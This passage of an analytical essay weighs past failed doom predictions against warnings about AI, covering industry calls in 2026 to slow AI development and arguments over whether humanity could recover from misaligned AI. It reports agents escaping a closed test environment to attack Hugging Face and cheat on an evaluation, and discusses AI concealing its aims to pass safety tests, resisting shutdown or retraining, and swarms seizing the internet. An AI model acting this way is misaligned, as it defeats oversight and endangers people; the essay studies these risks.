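### Outcomes that leave nobody to count

For human extinction, the record may have an even deeper flaw. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for estimating the chance of something from a short record. If it has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the estimate for the next trial is

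(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

If all 48 expired predictions had been predictions of human extinction, the rule would give the next one a 1 ÷ 50, or 2%, chance of being right. The rule assumes that every possible probability was equally likely at the start, which gives the first such prediction an even chance of being right. That is far too high, and anyone who began with a lower estimate would now be well below 2%.

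The objection from observer selection is that any observer would count zero extinctions, however great the danger had been. *Memetic Judo #1*, a list of replies to people who dismiss AI researchers as doomsday prophets, calls this survivorship bias. A prediction of extinction can be correct only once, and then nobody is left to record it. A count of zero therefore seems to tell us nothing about the danger.

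The dispute over this argument is clearer with an example in which 1,000 dangerous worlds each face a 10% chance of destruction on each of 48 occasions, and 1,000 safe worlds each face a 0.1% chance. About 6 of the dangerous worlds and 953 of the safe ones survive all 48 occasions. Historians in every surviving world have the same record of 48 failed prophecies.

Those who want to correct for observer selection stress that historians in a dangerous world and a safe one would have identical records, and so would feel equally reassured. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued that people will tend to underestimate the frequency of any catastrophe that would have prevented them from existing, because a planet that had recently suffered one would have no scientists to study the evidence.

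Their critics point out that 953 of the 959 surviving worlds are safe. A historian who knew nothing else should therefore be more than 99% confident of living in a safe one, so survival is evidence of safety. The philosopher Teruji Thomas argued in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that the supposed selection bias does not exist. An older thought experiment by the philosopher John Leslie supports the critics. Fifty expert marksmen in a firing squad all shoot at you, and you survive. You would be right to suspect that they missed on purpose, even though you would not be there to wonder about it if they had hit you.

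Defenders of the correction can reply that we know of only one world and have never compared its record with those of 958 others. The answer then depends on how people should reason about their own existence, and philosophers disagree about that. But the critics seem to be right about the firing squad, and if so, it goes too far to say that a record of survival is no evidence.

Among the 48 predictions, the dispute matters only for any that would have left no observers if they had come true. A drowned country or a collapsed ecosystem would leave plenty of people to record it, so when such a disaster doesn't happen, that is ordinary evidence that the forecast was wrong.

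Even where survival is good evidence, it concerns only the dangers that people have survived. The 81 years without nuclear war put a limit on how risky nuclear weapons have been, but not on the risk from a machine that nobody has built yet.

### The quarrel over AI

All these difficulties come up when people use the record against warnings about AI. *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023), from the newsletter Pessimists Archive, compares the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky to Ehrlich. It opens with the line "Sometime in the next 15 years, the end will come", lets the reader suppose that the words are Yudkowsky's, and then reveals that they are Ehrlich's. It calls both men fatalists and predicts that Yudkowsky will prove just as wrong.

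Ehrlich and Yudkowsky write in a similar tone, but that doesn't show that their arguments are alike. Ehrlich's forecast failed because farmers raised their yields sooner than he thought possible. That failure counts directly against Yudkowsky's argument only if his argument has a similar weak point, such as an assumption that no method of controlling AI will arrive in time. It may well have one, but the article hardly addresses this. The article does offer some other arguments, for instance that skill at chess is a poor guide to what an AI could do in the messy real world, but their strength doesn't depend on Ehrlich's record.

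"Fatalist" is also an odd word for someone who, as the same article reports, wants governments to track AI chip sales and destroy rogue data centres by airstrike. People who think that nothing can help do not usually propose policies. The sentence the article quotes from Yudkowsky describes the most likely result of *building* a superhumanly smart AI, so it is a conditional warning, though a very bleak one.

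Pessimists Archive makes a stronger point when it asks by what date Yudkowsky would admit he was wrong. Any forecaster ought to be able to answer a question like that. But a date may be the wrong criterion, since the predicted disaster depends on somebody building the machine. Under a fairer test, Yudkowsky would concede if people had lived safely alongside systems with a specified level of ability for an agreed number of years.

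On the blog Astral Codex Ten, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander attacked the practice of citing past panics to dismiss a new one. He was responding to a long thread about people who had once feared coffee, and he replied that people have also worried too little, for example about tobacco, lead in petrol and the tensions in Europe before 1914. Anyone making the argument would have to show that panics are more common than ignored dangers. Alexander thought that nobody had shown this and that perhaps nobody could.

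Alexander then pointed out that his own side makes the same mistake. The computer scientist Stuart Russell likes to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the prospect of atomic energy less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. This is a single example, so it proves as little about superintelligence as the coffee story does. Alexander allowed that an example could be weak evidence if someone had picked it at random from all the times people had worried. An example chosen because it was a false alarm shows only that there was at least one. The coffee story is also a bad example of a false alarm, because the kings who feared that coffee houses would breed revolution were partly right.

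The 2025 essay *The Doomers Were Right* argues that many people whom we now mock for fearing new technologies correctly foresaw what would be lost, and that later generations call them wrong because they no longer miss it. This is a useful warning about how people judge old predictions, at least where the loss was a skill or a way of life. It doesn't defend Ehrlich's prediction, since nobody could overlook the hundreds of millions of deaths he predicted by getting used to them.

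Alexander's argument works well against single anecdotes but less well against a series of similar cases. One of the blog's readers suggested that people who argue by analogy should "at least need to use close analogies", which seems a better standard than giving up on analogies altogether. If many verdicts have failed because the speaker assumed that no new remedy would appear, a new verdict that relies on the same assumption deserves less trust, whatever its subject. This would not apply to a verdict supported by a reason why no remedy *could* appear.

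Some people count the record in favour of the warnings. In *Memetic Judo #1*, Will Petillo sets aside religious prophecies and considers only predictions of doom that many relevant experts took seriously. Petillo lists, from memory, overpopulation as false, the ozone hole as true but averted, climate change as probably true without action, and nuclear war as true but averted. Petillo concludes that most such predictions described real threats to human existence and that people are still here because they acted.

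This is a more sensible category than "everyone who ever predicted disaster", but it has only four cases, and the scoring is generous. Nobody has shown that everyone would have died without the Montreal Protocol, though the world would have been a terrible place to live. Luck also seems to have played some part in avoiding nuclear war. Petillo acknowledges that the list is informal and subjective.

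Optimists can misuse the record too. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, ended *The Adolescence of Technology*, his early 2026 essay on the dangers of AI, with an appeal to history. He wrote that humanity in its darkest circumstances has a way of finding the strength and wisdom it needs, "seemingly at the last minute". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that this was indeed the record of Inspector Clouseau, the Flash and Buffy the Vampire Slayer. His point was that these characters always pull through because somebody wrote the story that way. Earlier in the piece, he had complained that people treat not having died yet as proof that a danger was overblown, and mentioned nuclear war as an example.

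Amodei's essay does not depend on its closing line. He writes that the odds are good *if* people act decisively and carefully, and he spends most of the essay on what they should do. He also calls the belief that doom is inevitable false and self-fulfilling. The closing line is harmless as encouragement but flawed as evidence because, like a list of failed prophecies, it includes only the times when people pulled through.

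People do not always rally at the last minute. On 26 July 1914 Grey proposed that Britain, France, Germany and Italy hold a conference to settle the crisis. Germany refused the next day, and within ten days most of the great powers were at war. The best rescues came before the last minute. Governments agreed to limit CFCs when most of the ozone layer was still intact. Canada closed its cod fishery only after the stock had collapsed, and took 32 years to reopen it.

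## What has been declared irreversible about AI, and what followed

In his January 2026 essay, shortly before the line about humanity pulling through at the last minute, Amodei wrote that "the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing the technology is fundamentally untenable." By September he was calling on the whole industry to slow down, and in November he announced that his company had postponed training its next model.

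People have declared at least four other things about AI to be settled: that somebody will build powerful AI, that its takeoff has begun, that nobody can take back a model once its developer has published it, and that catastrophe will follow. People often treat these as one claim, though a person can believe any one and reject the rest.

### Past the event horizon

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole beyond which nothing can escape, so the metaphor implies a point of no return. "Takeoff" is the AI field's word for a period in which AI improves very fast, typically because AI is doing much of the improving.

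Elsewhere in the essay, Altman expected that people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes. He declared the takeoff irreversible but left its outcome open, writing that the safety problems still needed solving and that society still had to decide what limits to set.

His metaphor also fits badly with his own description of progress as "one smooth curve" that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. Exponential growth looks like that from anywhere on the curve, so there is no special point to be past. If something doubles every year, each year adds about as much as all the earlier years put together, whether it is the third year or the thirtieth.

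The two halves of Altman's sentence need different tests. "The takeoff has started" would be wrong if progress returned to a slower pace and AI stopped contributing much to it. The evidence so far favours him. He expected systems capable of "novel insights" in 2026, and by August OpenAI's Astra model had solved or substantially advanced ten long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*. He also thought robots able to do real-world tasks might arrive in 2027.

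The "past the event horizon" claim is much harder to test. Fast progress can't confirm it, because fast progress may still be stoppable. Only a successful attempt to stop the takeoff could refute it. Someone falling into a large enough black hole would notice nothing at the moment of crossing, so the metaphor suits people who don't want to name a test.

Altman doesn't seem to hold the claim strictly, since he agreed in September 2026 that companies need to slow down. The two positions are consistent if the takeoff is unstoppable but its speed is still open. That would be a large concession, though, because a few extra years might decide whether the takeoff goes well.

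Elon Musk, who owns a rival AI company, has declared several times that the singularity has begun, using a loose term for the time when machines overtake human intelligence and start driving their own progress. In January 2026 he said that we had entered the singularity and compared it to an event horizon (LaPresse, 2026). In February he saw its beginning in a social network where AI agents talk to one another (Ma, 2026). In July he wrote "We are in the Singularity", and Altman told a podcast much the same.

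Electrek (2026) lists Musk's earlier misses. In 2024 he predicted that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as a person at most mental work, would arrive by 2025, and then he moved the date to 2026. His claim that "We are in the Singularity" is harder to disprove than those dated predictions because he hasn't said what we would see if it were false.

In July, agents running on OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment, reached the internet and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Brian Jackson, a technology analyst, told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) that month, in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, that escaping was only part of what the singularity would involve. The AI would also have to set its own goals and sustain itself. These agents were still pursuing a task people had given them, and OpenAI could shut them down.

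By Jackson's test, Musk and Altman spoke too soon. If the singularity only means that AI has started to speed up its own development, they were right or nearly so. Neither definition implies that people can no longer stop it. That claim would need a separate argument, which neither man gave with his announcement.

### Inevitable AI, published models and catastrophe

Amodei also wrote in the January essay that the creation of powerful AI "was probably inevitable the instant humanity invented the transistor". The word "probably" makes this a forecast, but it is hard to test. If somebody builds powerful AI next year, that will show only that nobody prevented it, not that it was inevitable. Believing the forecast can also help make it true, because a company that thinks its rivals will build powerful AI anyway has a reason to build it first.

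The claim that publishing a model is irreversible is better supported. A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The International AI Safety Report, written by about a hundred experts, concluded in January 2025 that once people can download the weights, nobody can withdraw every copy or make sure that every copy gets safety updates. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* makes the related point that developers can fix weaknesses in a closed model as they find them but have very little control over how people use an open one.

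In 2023, Meta let approved researchers download a model called LLaMA. Within about a week, somebody had posted the files publicly. Meta's takedown requests could remove links, but not the copies people had already saved.

Like the verdict about asbestos, this one describes something that has already happened, but it applies to the copies and not to the harm they do. If criminals use a published model to find holes in software, the software's owners can still fix them. Keeping a model closed doesn't entirely avoid the problem, because a stolen copy is as hard to recall as a published one. In July 2026 a group of companies that included Nvidia, Amazon and later OpenAI signed an open letter defending open weights. They pointed out that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*).

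Most declarations of catastrophe are conditional. When employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a joint statement on slowing AI, some added personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" and wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." Matthew Rahtz of Google wrote that avoiding catastrophic harm would take "much, much better coordination". Both thought that coordination was necessary and still possible.

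Eliezer Yudkowsky came closer to declaring the outcome settled in a post published on April Fools' Day 2022, which few readers took for a joke. He wrote that "survival is unattainable" and that people should aim to die with more dignity. But he measured dignity by how much an action improved humanity's odds of surviving, which makes sense only if those odds are above zero. The title of his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is again conditional.

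| Claim | Example | Kind of statement | What would show it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody will build powerful AI | Amodei, January 2026 | Forecast | People know how to build it and refrain for decades |
| Nobody can substantially slow AI | Amodei, January 2026 | Verdict, with an exception | Leading companies in several countries slow down and keep to it |
| The takeoff has begun and is past stopping | Altman, June 2025 | Verdict | Progress stalls, or people halt it |
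| Nobody can recall published weights | International AI Safety Report, January 2025 | Verdict | Somebody removes every copy of a widely downloaded model |
| Racing ahead will end in catastrophe | Gao, July 2026 | Conditional warning | Companies race to superhuman AI and nothing terrible follows |

The second row is the only one whose speaker has since tried to do what he had declared untenable, so it is the best one to apply the five questions to.

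### What Amodei declared in January

In that sentence he ruled out stopping AI or "substantially" slowing it. In the next paragraph he allowed for a "slight moderation", in which democracies could deny chips to authoritarian countries, gain a lead of a few years, and use it to build AI more carefully. How far he later changed his mind depends on how large one considers this exception.

Amodei was also an unusual person to give this verdict because he runs one of the few companies whose behaviour he was describing, whereas the treasurer of the indebted town had no vote on the waterworks.

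He gave three reasons why slowing was hopeless. The recipe for powerful AI was so simple, he argued, that if one company held back, others would get there nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies held back, authoritarian countries would carry on. Because there was no "meaningful enforcement mechanism", he did not see how anyone could persuade those countries to stop.

The verdict was final only on the assumption that countries would have no way to enforce a deal. If they could reliably verify and enforce one, the other two problems would be much smaller. The famine forecasts failed because of the same kind of assumption. Amodei had a decent case that no enforcement mechanism existed in January, but he gave no reason why people couldn't develop one.

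### From the June paper to the September essay

Five months later, two of his colleagues, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, took up that missing mechanism in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a post that Scientific American dates to 4 June. They wrote that the world would be better off with "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". They expected Anthropic to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

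They acknowledged that this would be hard. A training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and anyone who continued in secret while others stopped could take the lead. A credible pause would need rules for what triggers it, what ends it and who decides. They cited the treaty that banned intermediate-range nuclear missiles as proof that countries can verify compliance with an arms agreement, but added that such verification regimes took decades to build. One company could pause immediately on its own, but they thought this would mainly change who was ahead.

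The *Pacing the Frontier* statement was released on 28 July. It had 1,171 signatories at one early count and more than 1,200 by the next day, when Nolan (2026) reported on it in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The signatories, who included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The statement left open when anyone should use those tools.

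On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. Second, the Hugging Face attack had shown him what a misaligned group of agents might do if it were more capable.

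He proposed three steps. Companies would let outside evaluators work within the company with roughly an employee's access, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what others did.

*Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that Musk replied "Dario is right" and Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." Altman also promised to let outside evaluators in. The four biggest AI labs all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

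### Was slowing ever impossible?

Endorsements are easy to make, and they don't show that Amodei had misjudged the race in January. The competition is real, and a great deal of money depends on it. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, noted that other forces were still pushing for acceleration. But the summer's statements are evidence about what kind of race this is.

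Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the usual description in its title, a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by racing whatever the others do. In an invented example, a company gets 3 if everyone slows, 1 if everyone races, 0 if it slows alone, and 4 if it races while the others slow. Racing is better whether the others slow (4 instead of 3) or race (1 instead of 0), so everyone races and gets 1.

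Favaro and Clark described a different situation, which game theorists call an assurance game, where the obstacle is distrust. If Anthropic would slow down once others verifiably did, it must prefer slowing together to racing alone. Changing the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 2 represents this preference. Racing is still the better choice if the others race, but not if they slow. If *p* is the probability that the others will slow, the company's expected payoff is 3*p* from slowing and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing, so slowing is better whenever *p* is above one half.

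Whether giving up would hide the error depends on which game the companies are in. In an assurance game, the head of a leading company who says that slowing is untenable lowers everyone's estimate of *p*. The companies then race, which looks like proof that he was right. In a true prisoner's dilemma, his statement would make no difference. Nobody outside the companies knows which game they are in, and executives have an obvious reason to sound more cooperative than they are. But because the claim that slowing is untenable could help cause the racing that seems to confirm it, it needs better evidence than a few years in which nobody seriously tried to slow down.

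Some small steps suggest that the enforcement problem is not hopeless. According to Amodei's November essay, the White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and has backed putting evaluators inside companies. A hotline does far less than verify that somebody has stopped training a model, though early arms control between the superpowers also included one.

### A six-week delay

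On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the delay would last at least six weeks and that he would extend it if safety work fell short. No incident prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that its main purposes were to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve the model's alignment.

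Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Daniel Kokotajlo leads, gives the group's estimate of what the delay achieves. Its model estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low.

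The two men were measuring different things. Six weeks is a lot of time for a company to lose to its rivals. But researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere kept working during those weeks, and a training run that starts in January can use whatever they learned. Presumably that is why a 42-day delay shrinks to two or three days in the model.

Lifland was keener on another of Amodei's announcements. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei also wants a law that would set this wait at 60 to 90 days to begin with. The AI Futures Project estimated how much later two milestones would arrive:

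| Waiting period | AI matches top human AI researchers | AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, kept up throughout the takeoff | about 2 weeks later | about 4 weeks later |
| 60–90 days, from January 2027, for every improvement | about 2 months later | about 3.5–5 months later |

These are medians of very wide ranges from one group's model, but a short rule that applies every time seems to do more than one longer delay.

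The six weeks also need to be weighed against Anthropic's speed. The evaluation group METR estimated in the autumn that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, even a company that stopped all work for six weeks would make as much progress in the other 46 weeks of the year as it would have made in about 92 weeks at the previous year's pace. Anthropic is therefore moving more slowly than it might have, but probably still faster than it was in 2025.

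### Did the verdict fail?

On one reading, Amodei partly abandoned his own claim of impossibility within a year. In January he could not see how anyone would persuade authoritarian countries to stop, but in September he proposed trying to coordinate with them, "to the extent this is possible". He also wrote that slowing down enough to gain an extra year or two, and using that time well, could greatly reduce the risk. That is hard to reconcile with calling a substantial slowdown untenable. Four rival labs endorsed the idea, and one of them accepted a six-week delay.

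On the other reading, very little has changed. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". The January essay already allowed for a slight moderation, and two or three days is slight. Even the extra year or two could come out of the lead he had hoped to gain by withholding chips. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that Anthropic is still racing towards superintelligence while calling for restraint, which encourages others to race.

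The second reading is right about the results so far. Nobody has substantially slowed AI, so nobody has refuted the claim that it can't be done. But Amodei no longer treats the question as closed. He changed his mind without any breakthrough in verification, mostly because his view of the danger and of what could be done with more time had changed. That suggests his January verdict was partly a judgement about what was worth attempting, though he phrased it as a fact.

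The idea of a full pause has followed the same path, but not as far. Amodei calls it infeasible and undesirable, while Lifland wants companies to pause their AI research as soon as possible and the United States to use the time to negotiate an international deal. If the talks failed and China was set on racing, Lifland would have the companies resume as slowly as they could without losing. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, so a slowdown in one country would not be enough. Amodei rules this out as infeasible before anybody has tried it, though his objection that a pause is undesirable would stand even if negotiations succeeded.

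### The case against slowing

Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, thinks slowing down is a bad idea even if it is possible. In Paris in June 2025, he said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says about AI, and that people who want it to be safe should develop it in the open. In a podcast interview in January 2026, he argued that making AI work better is a large part of making it safe, and that constant talk of doom scares people out of investing in that work.

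In November 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Financial Times that "China is going to win the AI race". Within hours he had softened this prediction to a warning, saying in an Nvidia statement that China was "nanoseconds behind" and that America should win by racing ahead.

Huang has a point about reliability. A model that makes fewer mistakes about drug doses is both a better product and a safer one. Amodei even agrees with him about the past. He thinks a pause in 2023, when some people called for one, would have "made little sense", because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of later models from the weak ones of the time. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

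Huang and Amodei differ on whether further progress is still the best way to learn. The Hugging Face attack counts against Huang's view. The agents were good at breaking into computers and used that skill to pursue a high score, so more skill with the same aims would have made things worse. Amodei thinks safety researchers already have plenty to study in today's models but not enough time.

Both men have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that a faster race would need, and the investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of making a case for concentrating power with Anthropic. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the delay, so restraint apparently didn't frighten investors. But one day's trading is weak evidence, and the company had been public for less than two weeks.

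### A warning to check in 2027

In his September essay, Amodei also worried that six to twelve months later (12 March to 12 September 2027), a swarm of AI agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet". He meant agents about as misaligned as the ones that attacked Hugging Face but more capable. They would use a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers that defenders can't easily clear, and might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

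Amodei was talking about what a swarm could be capable of, so an ordinary September in 2027 would not refute him, especially if companies had tightened their safeguards because of warnings like his. One bad attack would not vindicate him either. The Mirai botnet of 2016 controlled about 600,000 devices at its peak and knocked many well-known websites offline for part of a day, but this was far short of taking down the entire internet.

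A fair test would measure capability directly. Evaluators could build a closed copy of a large network, defend it as well as real companies defend theirs, and see whether a swarm of the best available agents can seize and keep most of the machines. If no swarm comes close by 12 September 2027, the worry was at least premature. Amodei has called for outside evaluators inside every leading company, so someone should be able to run the test.

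## Whether the past routes to recovery would exist with misaligned AI

If a swarm of AI agents took over most of the internet, people would need to know whether they could take it back. The same question applies to any misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Forests, lakes and the ozone layer recovered under conditions that such an AI might remove.

### What recovery depended on

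People usually had years between the warning and the worst of the harm. They could measure the damage by inspecting tree crowns or testing lake water. Sulphur and chlorine could not resist being removed. Much of the pollution came from power stations and factories that engineers could refit or governments could close. Recovery also took persistent work, as when Borlaug worked for two decades before his wheat reached India in quantity. Sometimes it depended on something few people had counted on, such as that wheat or the scraps of Ecuadorian forest where supposedly extinct plants survived.

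The table compares the earlier cases with an AI takeover, which appears twice because people disagree about it so much. Some expect no recovery. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call the danger speculative and expect people to have many chances to correct their mistakes.

| Case | Years to act | Damage easy to measure | Cause did not fight back | Source could be turned off | People kept working | Remedy few had counted on |
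|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Yes | Only close calls | No, rivals react | No, the weapons remain | Yes | The taboo on using them |
| Famine in the 1970s | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Dwarf wheat |
| Ore Mountains forests | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lake Erie | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sewage yes, farm runoff no | Yes | No |
| Ozone layer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Substitute chemicals |
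| Missing species | Sometimes | No | Mostly | Sometimes | Often not | Overlooked survivors |
| Comatose patients | Often only days | Partly | Yes | No | Often not | Late natural recovery |
| AI takeover, if no recovery is possible | Perhaps months | No | No | Not once it has spread | Perhaps not in time | Unlikely |
| AI takeover, according to Narayanan and Kapoor | Decades | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Likely |

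Only the ozone layer had all six advantages. India fed itself although nobody could stop population growth, and the Ore Mountains recovered with equipment that engineers already understood. A disaster can therefore lack one or two of these advantages and still be reversible. The pessimistic row for AI is unusual because nearly every "no" in it results from the system being more capable than the people trying to stop it.

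### Kokotajlo's point of no return

The years available for action may end long before anyone notices a disaster. Kokotajlo, for whom the point of no return comes when people can no longer reduce the risk significantly, gave three examples in 2020. In none of them does an AI yet govern anything:

- A developer has confined a superhuman agent, but nobody knows how to align it. Rivals are about to build and release their own, and there isn't enough time to convince them of the danger.
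- Fairly weak AI systems have spread through the economy and are improving faster than the methods for making them safe. They earn so much money that political opposition prevents a slowdown.
- AI is good at little except persuasion, but it has made public debate so tribal that no government or AI project will take the risk seriously.

This definition is about lost influence and does not require disaster to be certain. Suppose the best available policy in 2027 would cut the risk of a takeover from 40% to 10%, but by 2030 the best one would cut it only to 38%. People would have passed Kokotajlo's point of no return between those years, even though they would still probably avoid a takeover. They would also find it hard to tell that they had passed it, because it might not be marked by any visible event.

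All three examples depend on guessing what other people will do, and such guesses have often been wrong. The example of weak systems spreading through the economy looks most like 2026, but opposition to slowing down was weaker than it seemed, because several leading companies came out in favour of a slower pace that year.

Kokotajlo does not act as if the point has passed. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox, he discussed how an American president might make a deal with China in 2028 or 2029 to slow AI down, and said his first principle was "buy time". Lawfare describes *AI 2040: Plan A*, the plan he published with his co-authors, as a way to delay superintelligence, and notes that he has already revised his estimate of how likely governments are to adopt it.

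### Why some people expect no recovery

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers would have to get a superhuman AI right on the first real try. They compare it to a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot reach after launch. Developers can correct an AI that is too weak to take over, but they need to know how it will behave once it is strong enough. If they find out by watching it take over, they don't get another attempt.

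The argument begins with the claim that a capable system, whatever its goal, will achieve less of it if people switch the system off or give it a different goal. The system therefore has a reason to resist both. While it is still weak, it also has a reason to behave well, because people would retrain it if they knew its aims.

Good behaviour is less informative when a misaligned system can conceal its aims. Suppose a system has a 20% chance of being misaligned, and a well-aligned system passes a safety test 99% of the time. If a misaligned one passes only 30% of the time, a pass lowers the chance of misalignment from 20% to 7%. If the misaligned system conceals its aims well enough to pass 95% of the time, a pass lowers the chance only to about 19%.

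An AI is software, so it can also run in many places at once, and switching off one copy need not stop the others. And it may act too fast for people to respond. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives the most careful recent argument about speed. Its 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and scientists at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

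Leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match experts at AI research, a single developer's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of researchers. These systems would help build better ones, which would do more research. Whether the process speeds up or peters out depends on *r*, the returns to research effort. Roughly, *r* is how many times AI software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort behind it doubles.

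If AI does all the research, each doubling of total effort takes 2^(1 − *r*) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes twelve months and *r* is 0.8, the next takes nearly fourteen, and progress slows. With an *r* of 1.2, the next takes about ten and a half months, and with 1.9, about six and a half. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates from 1.2 to 1.9 across three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else limited progress, the pace would rise tenfold in about a year and a half, so a year's worth of today's progress would take about five weeks.

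Several things might well hinder an intelligence explosion. Researchers need computing power for experiments, though the evidence is mixed on whether a shortage would stop the acceleration. Some tasks may be hard to automate, some fields lack data, and a training run can take three months or more. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, rightly stresses that the authors consider an intelligence explosion far from certain.

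They don't declare recovery impossible either. They write that once an intelligence explosion begins, "the window for action may close". GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary of the paper, mentions the risk that superintelligent systems "irreversibly escape human control", but also asks governments to prepare ways to shut down dangerous AI research. The warning is conditional and much milder than Yudkowsky and Soares's.

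### Why others expect many chances to correct it

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the world over decades, much as electricity did. For nearly forty years after Edison opened his first power station, electric motors did little for productivity, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and the work done in them. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are now old, but habits and organisations may still be slow to change.

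An AI also cannot learn everything at computer speed. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human within hours by playing against itself. But self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because a mistake on the road can kill someone, so developers had to expand their trials slowly.

Slow adoption also gives people chances to test a system. Before a company lets an AI make important decisions, the AI has to do well at less important ones. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine telling a robot to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it steals them, its owners shut it down and redesign it, long before anyone puts it in charge of a factory. Owners can also limit a system's access, audit and monitor it, and install circuit breakers that stop it automatically when something goes wrong.

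A system that only pretended to be safe might pass the small tests. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an important engineering problem, but no more than that. They point out that developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to help detect deception.

Catastrophic misalignment has been compared to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either going to hit or not, and further measurements showed that it would not. Research might likewise show that the true risk of catastrophic misalignment is zero. But measurements can also confirm that an asteroid will hit, so calling a risk speculative does not show that it is small.

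*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, disputes the inference that AI is like earlier technologies because its effects arrive gradually. It also rejects the claim that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs. The first objection seems right, because a gradual change can still lead to an unfamiliar situation. Slow adoption gives people more time to learn to control a machine, but they may still fail.

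### What the evidence of 2025 and 2026 adds

The evidence about time varies by institution. Hospitals and courts may be slow to adopt AI, but AI companies are not. According to Chan and colleagues, the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that some observers see such changes as a sign that fully automated research is coming, while others see an extension of ordinary software tools. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa took the second view in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, saying that more AI-written code shows the technology is helpful, rather than "a great leap".

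Narayanan and Kapoor can accept that AI research will speed up, because they think the risks come mainly from deploying AI and only secondarily from developing it. But the Hugging Face attack came from an internal evaluation, before any customer was involved. If a takeover could begin inside an AI company, slow adoption elsewhere would not delay it much.

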